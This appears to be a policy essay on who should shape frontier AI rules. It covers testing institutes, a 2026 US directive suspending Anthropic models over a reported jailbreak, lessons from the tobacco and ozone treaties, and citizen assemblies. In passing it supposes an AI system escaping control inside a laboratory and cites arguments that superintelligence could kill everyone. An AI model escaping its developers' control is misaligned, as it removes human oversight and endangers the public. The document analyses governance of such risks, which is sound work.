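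The members have since listed the testing practices they agree on and the questions they have not settled, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. After meeting in Seoul, they issued more detailed guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It includes advice on how to define the purpose of a test and choose the right test.

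Such details can change a result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. An institute that runs the task once has a 10% chance of seeing the model succeed, while one that runs it ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. Both could test the same model properly and report opposite findings. Bank supervisors had a similar problem in 1995, when banks' models produced widely different capital requirements for the same set of trades.

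The institutes can learn some things independently of the firms by testing any model already on the market. Their knowledge of unreleased models depends mainly on access. CAISI, the American testing body, gets access through agreements with developers, and a company that dislikes the results could decline to renew its agreement. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can demand a bank's records by law. Among the network's members, the European Commission has comparable power over AI developers under the AI Act.

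Each institute answers to its own government. The network's guidance is advisory and covers measurement, not when a government should stop a release, so companies currently have little to lobby over. They would have much more reason to lobby if governments made a licence depend on the network's tests, as capital requirements came to depend on the banks' models.

### The directive against Anthropic

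In June 2026 American officials showed that they could act much faster than a committee. Their order barring non-Americans from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached the company at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-American staff. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

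The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It considered this jailbreak minor and common to other companies' models.

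The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often done this by letter to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. An order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. If it did rest on the 2018 act, Anthropic would have had few ways to challenge it, because the act exempts these decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from most ordinary court review.

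The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had built a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts, each independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, although Anthropic could notice the attempts and close the account.

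Officials did have their own testers, at CAISI. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts did not find the original safeguards as weak as the order implied. But this is the regulated company's account of an unpublished test, and a model with strong safeguards in general can still have one serious gap. The public record doesn't show whether anyone in government checked the warning from Amazon, a competitor, before issuing the order.

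In practice, the officials answered to almost nobody but the president. They acted against a dominant firm at once, which counts against the idea that the industry controls them. They didn't state a rule that Anthropic had broken or that another company could follow. The Basel Committee is secretive about its meetings, but it publishes drafts and final standards, so any bank can find out how much capital it needs.

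### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the world's advanced computing. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's Scientific Panel estimated the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

On 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. By early October, they had produced a channel that is useful in an emergency and a timetable for more talks, but these don't limit what either country's developers may build.

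The officials on each side can share only what they know. American developers still report to their government largely by agreement, so the US government may not hear about an accident inside a company. Each government also has a reason to keep quiet about an incident that would reveal a weakness or a new capability, and the other has no inspectors who could discover it.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, shows both the promise and the limits of such channels. Their naval officers then met every year to review dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. Both navies had usually been present, so each could check the other's account against its own. If an AI system escapes control inside an American or Chinese laboratory, the other government may have no account of its own to compare. The channel would work better for an attack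 that crosses a border, because the victim would also have evidence.

The officials answer to Trump and Xi. Other countries have no part in the dialogue, though an accident could affect them, and both powers are recruiting them to separate initiatives. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring rapid growth in AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

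### When the government has its own stake

Governments buy AI for their armed forces and want their own companies to win foreign customers. An official who is independent of every AI company can therefore still be under pressure to judge a model by something other than its safety. Haselmann and colleagues found a similar danger in Basel, but a government's military interest in AI is much greater than its interest in any bank's risk model.

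The directive is a difficult case. In February 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 5 June, a week before the directive, Trump signed a security memorandum that tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Just Security notes that the designation led some people to suspect that the government was targeting Anthropic. If the company is right that other models had the same flaw, that would support their suspicion.

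However, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to DW, so Anthropic wasn't the only company that officials restrained. Officials worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might misuse advanced models, and a neutral regulator could share that worry. But the order's breadth doesn't fit that worry well, since it also excluded allies and Anthropic's own engineers. Hostility to the company could explain the breadth, but haste could explain it equally well.

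According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. Those interests include both protecting hospitals from cyberattack and selling more American software. Because the government didn't publish its conditions, outsiders can't tell which of these Anthropic had to satisfy.

An official who puts national security first has not necessarily been captured. Voters may want that, and an elected government has a better claim to decide such questions than a company or a committee of experts. But foreigners who use the model have no vote, and even Americans can't judge the decision without knowing the reasons for it. For Basel, Lall recommended following proper procedures and keeping supervisors at a distance from the banks, but more distance from the AI companies would do little about pressure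 from within the government.

Separating the testers from officials who promote the industry would do more. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports and whose secretary reportedly issued the June order. Its testers would have to contradict their own secretary if they thought the order was a mistake or that he had lifted it too early. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulation to a new agency.

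## Excluding an industry or using its experts: the tobacco and ozone treaties

Governments that own tobacco companies have the same conflict of interest the Atomic Energy Commission had, because they earn money from a product that their health ministries want people to give up. Members of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty have agreed to separate selling tobacco from regulating it, and to keep the whole industry, private or state-owned, away from decisions about tobacco control. Under the ozone treaty, governments instead recruited engineers from the affected industries to assess what was technically possible before a vote. Companies have no vote under either treaty, so the two differ mainly over whether governments should take an industry's advice.

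### What the tobacco treaty rules out

The World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in 2005 and has 183 members. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", within the limits of their own law. In 2008 the members adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which start from the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Tobacco is addictive and deadly, so the companies lose customers when a health policy succeeds. The members also relied on experts' findings, based on tobacco companies' internal documents, that the industry had tried for years to subvert the work of governments and the WHO.

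| What governments should do | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry; codes it offers in place of law; laws drafted by it or with it; its employees on policymaking bodies or treaty delegations; its gifts and payments to officials; tax breaks |
| Limit | Meetings, to those strictly necessary for regulating the companies, and in public where possible |
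| Require companies to disclose | Production, market share, revenue, marketing, lobbying, philanthropy and political donations, with penalties for false information |

The companies must therefore still inform governments, but they may not draft, co-sign or decide, and governments consult them only where regulation requires it.

Members of the tobacco treaty are only "encouraged" to follow the guidelines on Article 5.3. Jacob (2018), in *Administering the Mark of Cain*, says negotiators softened the article from an earlier draft that would have told governments to avoid "harmful interference" by the industry. Jacob, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, says no delegation suggested that the article ban the industry from taking part in policymaking. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, supported his work. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate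 influence in health policy making*, give the guidelines more weight because the members adopted them jointly, and such later agreements count in interpreting a treaty under international law.

### Closing the treaty's meetings

The tobacco treaty's members originally opened their conferences to the public unless they decided to restrict a session. Tobacco companies got in with badges meant for the public, according to the campaign group Corporate Accountability (2018). At the 2012 conference in Seoul, the members closed most of the working sessions to the public and the press.

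In Moscow two years later, Australia proposed that visitors sign a declaration that they had no ties to the industry. Other governments replied that nobody could verify such declarations, and the members asked all the visitors to leave. In an email that day, Koddermann (2014) reported that no government had objected. The members also refused observer status to INTERPOL, the international police organisation, because of its relationship with the cigarette maker Philip Morris International. They turned down the World Farmers Organization as well, mainly because they feared it might act for the industry.

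At the 2016 conference, the members excluded the public again and stopped keeping word-for-word records of the working sessions. Jacob objects that outsiders can no longer tell which government proposed what. The members had wanted to keep out the tobacco industry, but the measures also reduced public scrutiny of governments. Accredited campaign groups could still attend, and Jacob complains that small delegations without lawyers depend on them for legal advice.

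Companies can still reach the conference through a government's delegation. Since 2018, each government has had to declare that it observed Article 5.3 when choosing its delegates, according to Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*. At the November 2025 conference in Geneva, a delegate from an EU country said that many delegations repeated the same arguments, sometimes word for word, and had probably received instructions from the industry. Swissinfo's *La lotta mondiale contro il tabacco è ostacolata dalle ingerenze dell'industria* reports that the members postponed until 2027 two items on nicotine addiction and protection from the industry's interests and health claims.

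### How far governments follow the rule

Fooks and colleagues compared 24 of the guidelines' 34 specific recommendations with laws, official codes and government reports from 155 members. They counted a recommendation as adopted if a country had at least partly adopted it by January 2015. On average, countries had adopted 16% of the recommendations, or fewer than four of the 24. Only eight countries had adopted more than half.

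Counting partial measures as full ones made these scores too high. But the researchers probably missed informal practices, because they worked mainly from documents and only 15 of the 104 governments they emailed replied. Neither problem is likely to change the finding that most governments had done very little.

The researchers found several common weaknesses, though they did not test statistically which countries would do worst. Most of the measures came from general laws on conflicts of interest or party funding, which often exempt ministers or heads of state. New rules written for the treaty usually applied only to health ministries and ignored groups acting on the industry's behalf. Governments also rarely required companies to disclose their political activities, so officials struggled to identify those groups. In Latvia, for example, a 2010 law barred the industry from the committee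 on smoking, but someone with links to Philip Morris reportedly worked on tax policy in the finance ministry.

Interviews suggest that many officials outside health ministries don't know the rule exists. Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues (2022), in *Norms, rules and policy tools*, spoke to 115 officials, campaigners and others in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, all of which had adopted measures under Article 5.3. Health officials generally supported the rule. One official elsewhere in government didn't recognise the article and said "there are so many articles we deal with". A trade official in Uganda accepted there was a conflict of interest but thought his ministry had to support the economy.

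The pattern had not changed much by March 2026. WHO's *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* (2026), a synthesis of interviews with six tobacco control advocates, identifies parliaments as the industry's most persistent route of influence, because legislators are often exempt from the rules on contact with the industry. Peru made faster progress after it put Article 5.3 into a law that covered the whole government. Six advocates are a small and committed group, but they describe the same gaps that Fooks and colleagues found in the documents.

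### Continued influence in 2025 and 2026

In the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, campaigners grade governments on how well they follow Article 5.3. *Public Health Besieged by Industry Interference* (Assunta, 2025) reports that, in the latest edition, legislators in 14 of 100 countries had introduced bills favouring the industry, accepted input that delayed tobacco laws, or promoted legislation that benefited it. In more than 60 countries, the industry had persuaded governments to delay, reduce or forgo tobacco taxes, or to exempt some products. A finance ministry can have other reasons not to raise a tax, so the second figure probably overstates the industry's influence.

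Members of the European Parliament declared 431 meetings with the tobacco industry between July 2024 and September 2026, compared with just over 100 in the previous five-year term, according to The Leader's *Europe cannot let Big Tobacco shape its next generation of tobacco laws* (2026). That is roughly nine times as many per month. But the Parliament only began requiring all its members to declare meetings in late 2023, so some of the increase comes from better disclosure. The EU was also revising two tobacco laws when the meetings took place.

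The tobacco industry also works through other groups. *EU must wake up to Big Tobacco's overlooked ally* (Kennedy, 2026) summarises a study of 103 American Chambers of Commerce around the world. The study found that 80 had tobacco companies as members and 59 had promoted at least one position favourable to the industry since 2010. In Bulgaria, legislators advanced a complete ban on e-cigarettes after a 14-year-old boy died, then narrowed it to disposable devices after the local chamber objected. The order of events suggests that the chamber influenced the legislators, but doesn't show that it did.

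Evidence on whether exclusion reduces smoking is weak on both sides. Across 30 countries, *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* found weaker tobacco control where interference was greater. But a weak government might both admit lobbyists and neglect public health, so the interference may not have caused the weaker control. Benjamin Dessart of Universal Corporation, a tobacco leaf merchant, argued the opposite at an industry conference in September 2026. According to Tobacco Reporter's *GTNF Keynote Challenges Tobacco Control’s Approach* (2026), he found that across 48 European countries, there was no significant relationship between how fully a country had implemented the treaty and how much its tobacco use had fallen.

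With only 48 countries, his test would count any correlation weaker than about 0.28 as insignificant. He also tested the treaty as a whole rather than Article 5.3. His own examples give little support for consulting the industry. He praised the United States, which never joined the treaty, for engaging with stakeholders, and tobacco use there fell by 23.4% between 2000 and 2025. It fell further in Britain, Austria, Sweden and Norway, the four treaty members he cited.

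### What governments lose by excluding tobacco companies

Dessart and Jacob both argue that the rule shuts out people with relevant knowledge. Health officials dominate the treaty's meetings, and Jacob says they know little about trade law, jobs or intellectual property. His best example of excluded expertise is INTERPOL, because a treaty that tries to stop cigarette smuggling would benefit from the advice of international police. He also suspects some health officials of using the treaty to win policies their own governments would reject after hearing from everyone affected.

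Defenders of the rule can answer that regulators don't need the industry's advice to raise a tax or ban an advertisement. Regulators do need the industry's data on what its products contain and emit, and the treaty's members have agreed that companies should disclose it and that laboratories independent of the industry should check it. Governments can also get information on smuggling from their own police and customs officers. INTERPOL did have expertise, but Philip Morris had pledged it €15 million in 2012, so the members had reason to worry about its independence.

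Excluding the farmers is harder to defend. Tobacco growers know which other crops would be profitable on their land, and the treaty commits its members to promoting such alternatives. Governments can hear from growers at home, but excluding the growers' international association made it harder to learn from them at the conference. A narrower rule could have admitted farmers to discussions of replacement crops if they disclosed any payments from cigarette companies.

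### The ozone treaty and DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The next year DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. It then opposed further regulation for a decade.

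In September 1986, DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont still refused to give up the chemicals. In early March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

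The science explains the timing of that announcement better than it explains the change in 1986. By 1986 DuPont also faced possible American regulations that would not bind its foreign competitors, whereas an international limit would bind them too. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company saw a commercial advantage in a ban.

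The industry had largely abandoned its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, according to Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), which counts against the popular story that DuPont had a finished substitute waiting. But a company can see that a ban would create a market for a substitute before it has one to sell. If the substitute earns three times as much profit per kilogram as the old chemical, for example, the company can sell a third as much and make the same total profit.

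### What the technical panels did

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees examine whether an industry could do without a chemical, by what date and at what cost. Many of their experts have come from companies that made or used the chemicals. These experts serve as individuals, and their terms of reference don't allow them to recommend policy.

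Only governments vote under the ozone treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts to a chemical the treaty already controls, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The decision then binds every member without new ratification.

In 1989 the first technical panel concluded that countries could cut their use of the main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. The next year governments agreed to end production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The committee on halons, a group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, found that much of the halon was used in testing and training, and that fire services could largely end this use. Halon recycled from old equipment could then cover the most important remaining needs.

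Parson attributes much of the treaty's success to these panels. Before 1987, governments had struggled to get reliable assessments of alternatives because the people who understood the technology worked for companies with little reason to help. Once the treaty required cuts, companies that depended on CFCs needed alternatives quickly, and they sent capable engineers to the panels partly to learn what others had found. Electronics firms, for instance, wanted a new way to clean circuit boards and had no interest in protecting sales of the old solvent. The order of events therefore mattered. Governments had already decided to cut CFCs, so industry experts mostly advised them on how fast they could go.

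### Where the experts' interests got in the way

An expert from a chemical company may still favour alternatives that the company can sell. DuPont and its competitors promoted hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 1992 Greenpeace worked with a struggling East German manufacturer on a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, which are cheap and which anyone can produce. Larger manufacturers warned that it could catch fire, but Greenpeace could refute this objection with a working refrigerator, and several of those manufacturers were soon selling similar models.

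Methyl bromide caused more lasting trouble. Farmers used this gas to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Governments agreed to phase it out in developed countries by 2005, except for "critical uses" without a feasible alternative. An expert committee advised on each exemption request. Its members included people with ties to agriculture and fumigation, and its advice directly affected how much gas particular growers could buy.

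For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for about 9,500 tonnes, or 37% of what it had used in 1991. Brian Gareau's *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) describes how the American government and strawberry growers defended these requests. Some growers did face real difficulties, because an alternative that worked in one soil or climate could fail in another. That variation also made exaggerated claims harder to identify. Governments later tightened the disclosure rules, and in 2012 they adopted conflict-of-interest guidelines for all the technical panels. These guidelines can require a member to withdraw from a discussion.

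### When exclusion works

The chemical industry could survive the end of CFCs because companies could sell replacements, and their customers still had refrigerators. Cigarette companies have more to lose if people stop smoking, although some hope to replace those sales with other nicotine products. The makers of methyl bromide had little to gain from growers who switched to steam or crop rotation.

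| | Tobacco | CFCs | Methyl bromide | Tests for frontier AI | A halt to more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy aim to end the product? | Increasingly | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | No | Yes, above a chosen limit |
| Are there substitutes? | Smokers can quit; companies promote other nicotine products | Few in 1987, many within a decade | For most uses, at varying cost | None needed | Existing or specialised models, for some purposes |
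| Can companies gain from strict rules? | Rarely | Yes, by selling replacements | Producers and growers mostly lose | Yes, if tests burden rivals more | Possibly the leaders, for a time |
| Can outsiders check claims? | Largely | Largely | Partly | Partly, with access to the model | Computing use largely; new training methods much less |

Excluding an industry does the public the least harm when regulators can get the facts elsewhere, and the most good when the companies would lose from any effective policy. Tobacco meets both conditions fairly well. CFCs met neither, because industry engineers had knowledge that governments needed and many of their employers could gain by sharing it. Methyl bromide was an awkward case because regulators needed local knowledge from people who would lose money by giving it honestly.

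AI fits none of these approaches completely. A test for cyberattack capabilities may delay a developer by a few weeks and help sell the model to cautious customers. The developer also knows things about the model that an outsider would take months to discover. For such tests, governments have good reason to follow the ozone treaty's approach and put independent evaluators and engineers from several companies on a panel, but let only officials vote.

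A halt to the development of more capable AI is closer to the tobacco case than to the ozone case. It would end the product that investors are paying for, and no substitute would obviously earn the companies as much. Still, a company with the best existing model might welcome a short global halt, because it could go on selling that model without paying to train a successor, and its rivals could not catch up. It might resist a long halt, or one that also restricted the models it already sells.

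Adopting the tobacco guidelines for AI would end several existing arrangements. Governments would have to reject the White House accord, a voluntary agreement with the industry. The AI executive who advises President Trump could not sit on a body that sets AI policy. Officials could still test a company's model, because regulation requires it, but they would need a legal right to do so rather than a voluntary agreement. Governments would also have to decide who belongs to the industry, which is harder for AI than for tobacco. Banks, hospitals and universities use or adapt AI models, and many researchers receive money or computing power from the developers.

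### The case against a company veto

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. In an online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they warn governments against plans that depend on negotiating with the companies. Their argument has roughly six premises.

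1. The world needs a globally coordinated halt in the race to superintelligence.
2. The heads of the AI companies will strongly object to any plan that would work.
3. No executive could stop the race even if he agreed. Sam Altman's investors might replace him, and if OpenAI did close, another company or country would carry on.
4. The executives do not seem honest or law-abiding enough to make deals with.
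5. Policymakers need expertise in making chips, building data centres and checking foreign compliance, and have much less need for people who are good at building ever more capable AI.
6. A plan that fails when one company refuses cannot protect the world.

They conclude that the companies should have no vote or veto over a halt. They go further with policymakers who accept the danger, advising them to give the heads of the companies no "sway" at all and to consult independent researchers, outside scientists and business leaders with no stake in the race.

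The conclusion about a veto doesn't need all six premises. If a halt is necessary and a company might refuse it, giving that company a veto puts the halt at risk, even if its chief executive is honest. The third premise explains why one company's promise would not be enough, which is a separate reason for a binding rule. The fourth is mainly about whether to listen to executives, and it is the least well supported because it rests partly on private dealings that readers can't check. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would like to be wrong about it, and they name Hassabis, with low confidence, as the least bad choice if policymakers need to hear from an executive.

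### Replies to the argument

Many people reject the first premise because they doubt that superintelligence is near or think developers can make it safe. People who think testing and gradual regulation are enough do not need a plan that works even if every company refuses to halt. But rejecting a halt does not by itself justify giving companies a veto. Governments let no company veto the limits on CFCs, though many companies eventually cooperated.

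DuPont's history also casts some doubt on the second premise. The company resisted national rules that would not have bound foreign competitors, but it supported an international limit. An AI executive who continues development mainly for fear of losing to a rival could likewise accept a halt that bound everyone, and several executives describe their own position this way. Amodei has proposed that companies slow down together, and Hassabis wants a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown in an emergency. Neither has agreed to an indefinite global halt, and a government that waited for their agreement could wait a very long time.

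Suleyman and Bremmer argue that an agreement will fail if it excludes the people who control the technology, which is an objection to the sixth premise. The objection is strongest for governments with no frontier developer in their jurisdiction, since the June order against Anthropic showed that Washington can act without a company's consent. The companies' power over a halt is more likely to be political. If their lobbying keeps a government from acting, they have an effective veto that doesn't come from a treaty, so removing their formal seats would not end it.

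The premise about expertise may be the weakest. A halt needs a definition of what developers must stop doing, and governments would have to keep tightening any limit on computing as training methods improve. The companies hold some of the best evidence of that progress. Turning to chip and data centre experts would not avoid the conflict of interest, since Nvidia and the big cloud providers would lose sales too. Retired engineers, chip buyers and equipment makers could supply some of the same knowledge with less at stake.

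Governments can let companies testify without letting them decide. Under the Montreal Protocol, engineers could explain whether an alternative to a chemical worked, but governments still set the date for phasing the chemical out. Even the tobacco treaty allows the contact with companies that regulation requires. Governments planning an AI halt could ask developers how to stop a training run safely or which new methods save the most computing, without asking them whether the halt should happen.

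Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that testifying also lets companies influence officials. Executives may frighten officials with talk of Chinese competition or overwhelm them with technical objections. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser with a large enough conflict of interest conveys no information through unsupported statements. The companies would have a very large conflict of interest over a halt, so governments should ask for evidence they can check, such as training records and test results, and penalise false answers. They could take this evidence from named engineers in public, let independent evaluators question them, and exclude everyone with a financial interest before drafting begins.

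## Citizens and civil society in AI decisions

If a government takes evidence from the companies but excludes them from the drafting, its officials write the rules alone. That protects the public only if the officials aren't already on the companies' side. *Tripartism* (1991), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a check on such officials: adding a public-interest group to the dealings between a regulator and a company. The group would see everything the regulator sees and have a seat in negotiations. It could also take the company to court under the same law as the regulator, so an official who went easy on the company could no longer protect it.

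### Why add a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite started with why regulators and companies cooperate. A company can follow the purpose of a rule or look for ways round it, and a regulator can overlook small slips or punish every one. Both do better with good faith and flexibility than with constant fighting, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Cooperation can last if they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can retaliate next time. But officials who have discretion and know a company well can also easily trade leniency for favours. A government could rotate its officials or take away their discretion, but it would lose much of the cooperation. If a third party is watching, officials can stay flexible and still have reason to fear exposure.

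The company might capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the position, so that another could replace one that had grown too close to the company. The group might also be unreasonable and punish the company even when it cooperates, leaving it no reason to do so. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that competition and experience of real negotiations would favour more responsible groups.

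Admitting more groups makes regulatory capture harder but obstruction more likely. Suppose five groups can see the files and sue, and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing when a regulator has become too lenient. The chance that at least one notices is 83%. But if each also has a 10% chance of suing over a good settlement, the chance that at least one sues is 41%. The US Clean Air Act partly solves this problem. It lets anyone sue a polluter, but they must normally give 60 days' notice and cannot proceed if the government is already diligently pursuing the breach in court.

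No public-interest group had such powers in June 2026, when American officials negotiated with Anthropic over its suspended models. A group with access to the files could have asked whether CAISI's tests supported the order. The right to sue Anthropic would not have helped, because the worry was that the government had been too harsh. The group would have needed a right to challenge the government. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues for a similar right, which would let the public contest decisions collectively to guard against arbitrary and exclusionary decisions as well as mistakes.

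Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Bogen asks what happens when those evaluators find a problem. She also co-wrote a paper warning that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. A public-interest group would therefore need some say over what the evaluators look for.

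### Civil society at the AI summits

Civil society groups have gradually gained more access to the AI summits that governments have held since 2023. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) traces this access. Few groups took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The campaign group Connected by Data organised its own People's Panel on AI in the same month as the summit, partly in response to the summit's narrow focus, according to Computer Weekly. For the 2025 summit in Paris, the organisers set up a steering committee and working groups with outside members, but restricted access to the main summit.

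The 2026 summit in New Delhi was much more open. The Indian government set up expert groups, accredited events before the summit and admitted the general public. Hickok and her co-authors held a side event for more than 400 people. Still, civil society could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the final declaration. Its commitments are voluntary, and it has no mechanism for tracking whether anyone keeps them.

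Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" at the summits, where organisers invite civil society to speak but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They blame the way the summits are run. There is no permanent secretariat, so groups can't plan or raise money far ahead, and there is no standard procedure for getting outside contributions into the final text. They want sessions where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together.

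Their evidence is mainly about access and procedure. They don't track which proposals governments accepted, and as organisers of a side event they have a stake in wider participation. They also credit outside groups with helping to bring sovereignty and fairness into the discussions. This is some influence over the agenda, although India's priorities as host could explain much of the change. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the groups had no right to the governments' information, no seat in the negotiations and nothing to enforce.

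More access may also have made it harder to agree on what to ask for. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) describes a programme in New Delhi so broad and fragmented that it was difficult to build a coalition. The organisation recommends concentrating on a few aims that could make progress within two years. Its candidates include limits on dangerous uses and better incident reporting. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to include ordinary people in these processes through community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. In July 2026 it sent recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue.

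### A civic assembly in Snohomish County

In spring 2026, residents of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, spent three weekends deciding how their county government should use AI, in one of the best-documented recent exercises of this kind. Their question was much narrower than how to govern frontier AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) follows the assembly from the invitations to the final vote. The assembly began after reporters found local officials using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy.

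The organisers, led by the non-profit Civic Genius, wrote to thousands of residents and chose a demographically representative group from those who replied. They paid each member $500 and provided childcare, which helped people who rarely have time for public meetings. KNKX counts 29 members, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40, perhaps because some of those chosen dropped out.

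Members heard from law and technology professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence plate readers and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member asked, with an expletive, "Why are we here if they're already using this?" Members acted out scenes, such as a heart attack patient dealing with an obtuse automated operator, then wrote proposals and commented on one another's with sticky notes.

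The county executive kept county employees from addressing the assembly, to protect the assembly's independence. A councillor had recommended sending IT staff, and several members wanted to question the people whose work they were writing rules for. The executive could have let staff answer questions in public and then leave before the drafting. Some members also complained that facilitators kept steering them away from the environmental impact of data centres. They wrote their own recommendations on it, which the organisers agreed to print as an appendix.

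A proposal needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and 35 passed. Members recommended that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, that humans always make final decisions, and that residents have legal recourse if the county leaks their data. They also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79%. That is 23 votes out of 29, so if everyone voted it failed by one. (Forty voters could not have produced 79%.)

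The high threshold partly makes up for the small group. If 24 of 29 randomly chosen residents support a proposal, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 92%, so most residents would probably support it after the same briefings. However, only people who answered the letter could take part, and they may have been unusually interested in politics or AI. The threshold also let six people block a proposal that the other 23 wanted.

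*Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that assembly members took their report to the county council in July and that the council recognised their work. The council didn't have to adopt any of the proposals. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, the plan was for councillors to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals they would implement and why. New America invited the public to discuss the assembly on 2 November, and its announcement mentions the 35 recommendations but no resulting law.

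*Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, points out that people often find it easier to take part directly in local government than in national politics. But while a county can change the software its staff use, it can't tell OpenAI how to train a model. National governments and companies make most decisions about frontier AI, and participation is harder to arrange at those levels.

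### What governments and companies did with the answers

Taiwan's government acted on a similar exercise within months. In 2024, during a wave of deepfake investment scams, it recruited 447 representative citizens through a text-message lottery to deliberate online. Support for making platforms disclose how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 percentage points after participants considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. New anti-fraud legislation then made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required disclosure of deepfakes, according to *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026). The government may have wanted such a law anyway, and few voters defend scammers, so this was an easier test of citizens' influence than a law on frontier models would be.

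The European Commission has been less definite about how it will respond to a citizens' panel that finished in November 2026. About 150 randomly chosen Europeans spent three months on democratic resilience, including AI, and produced 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

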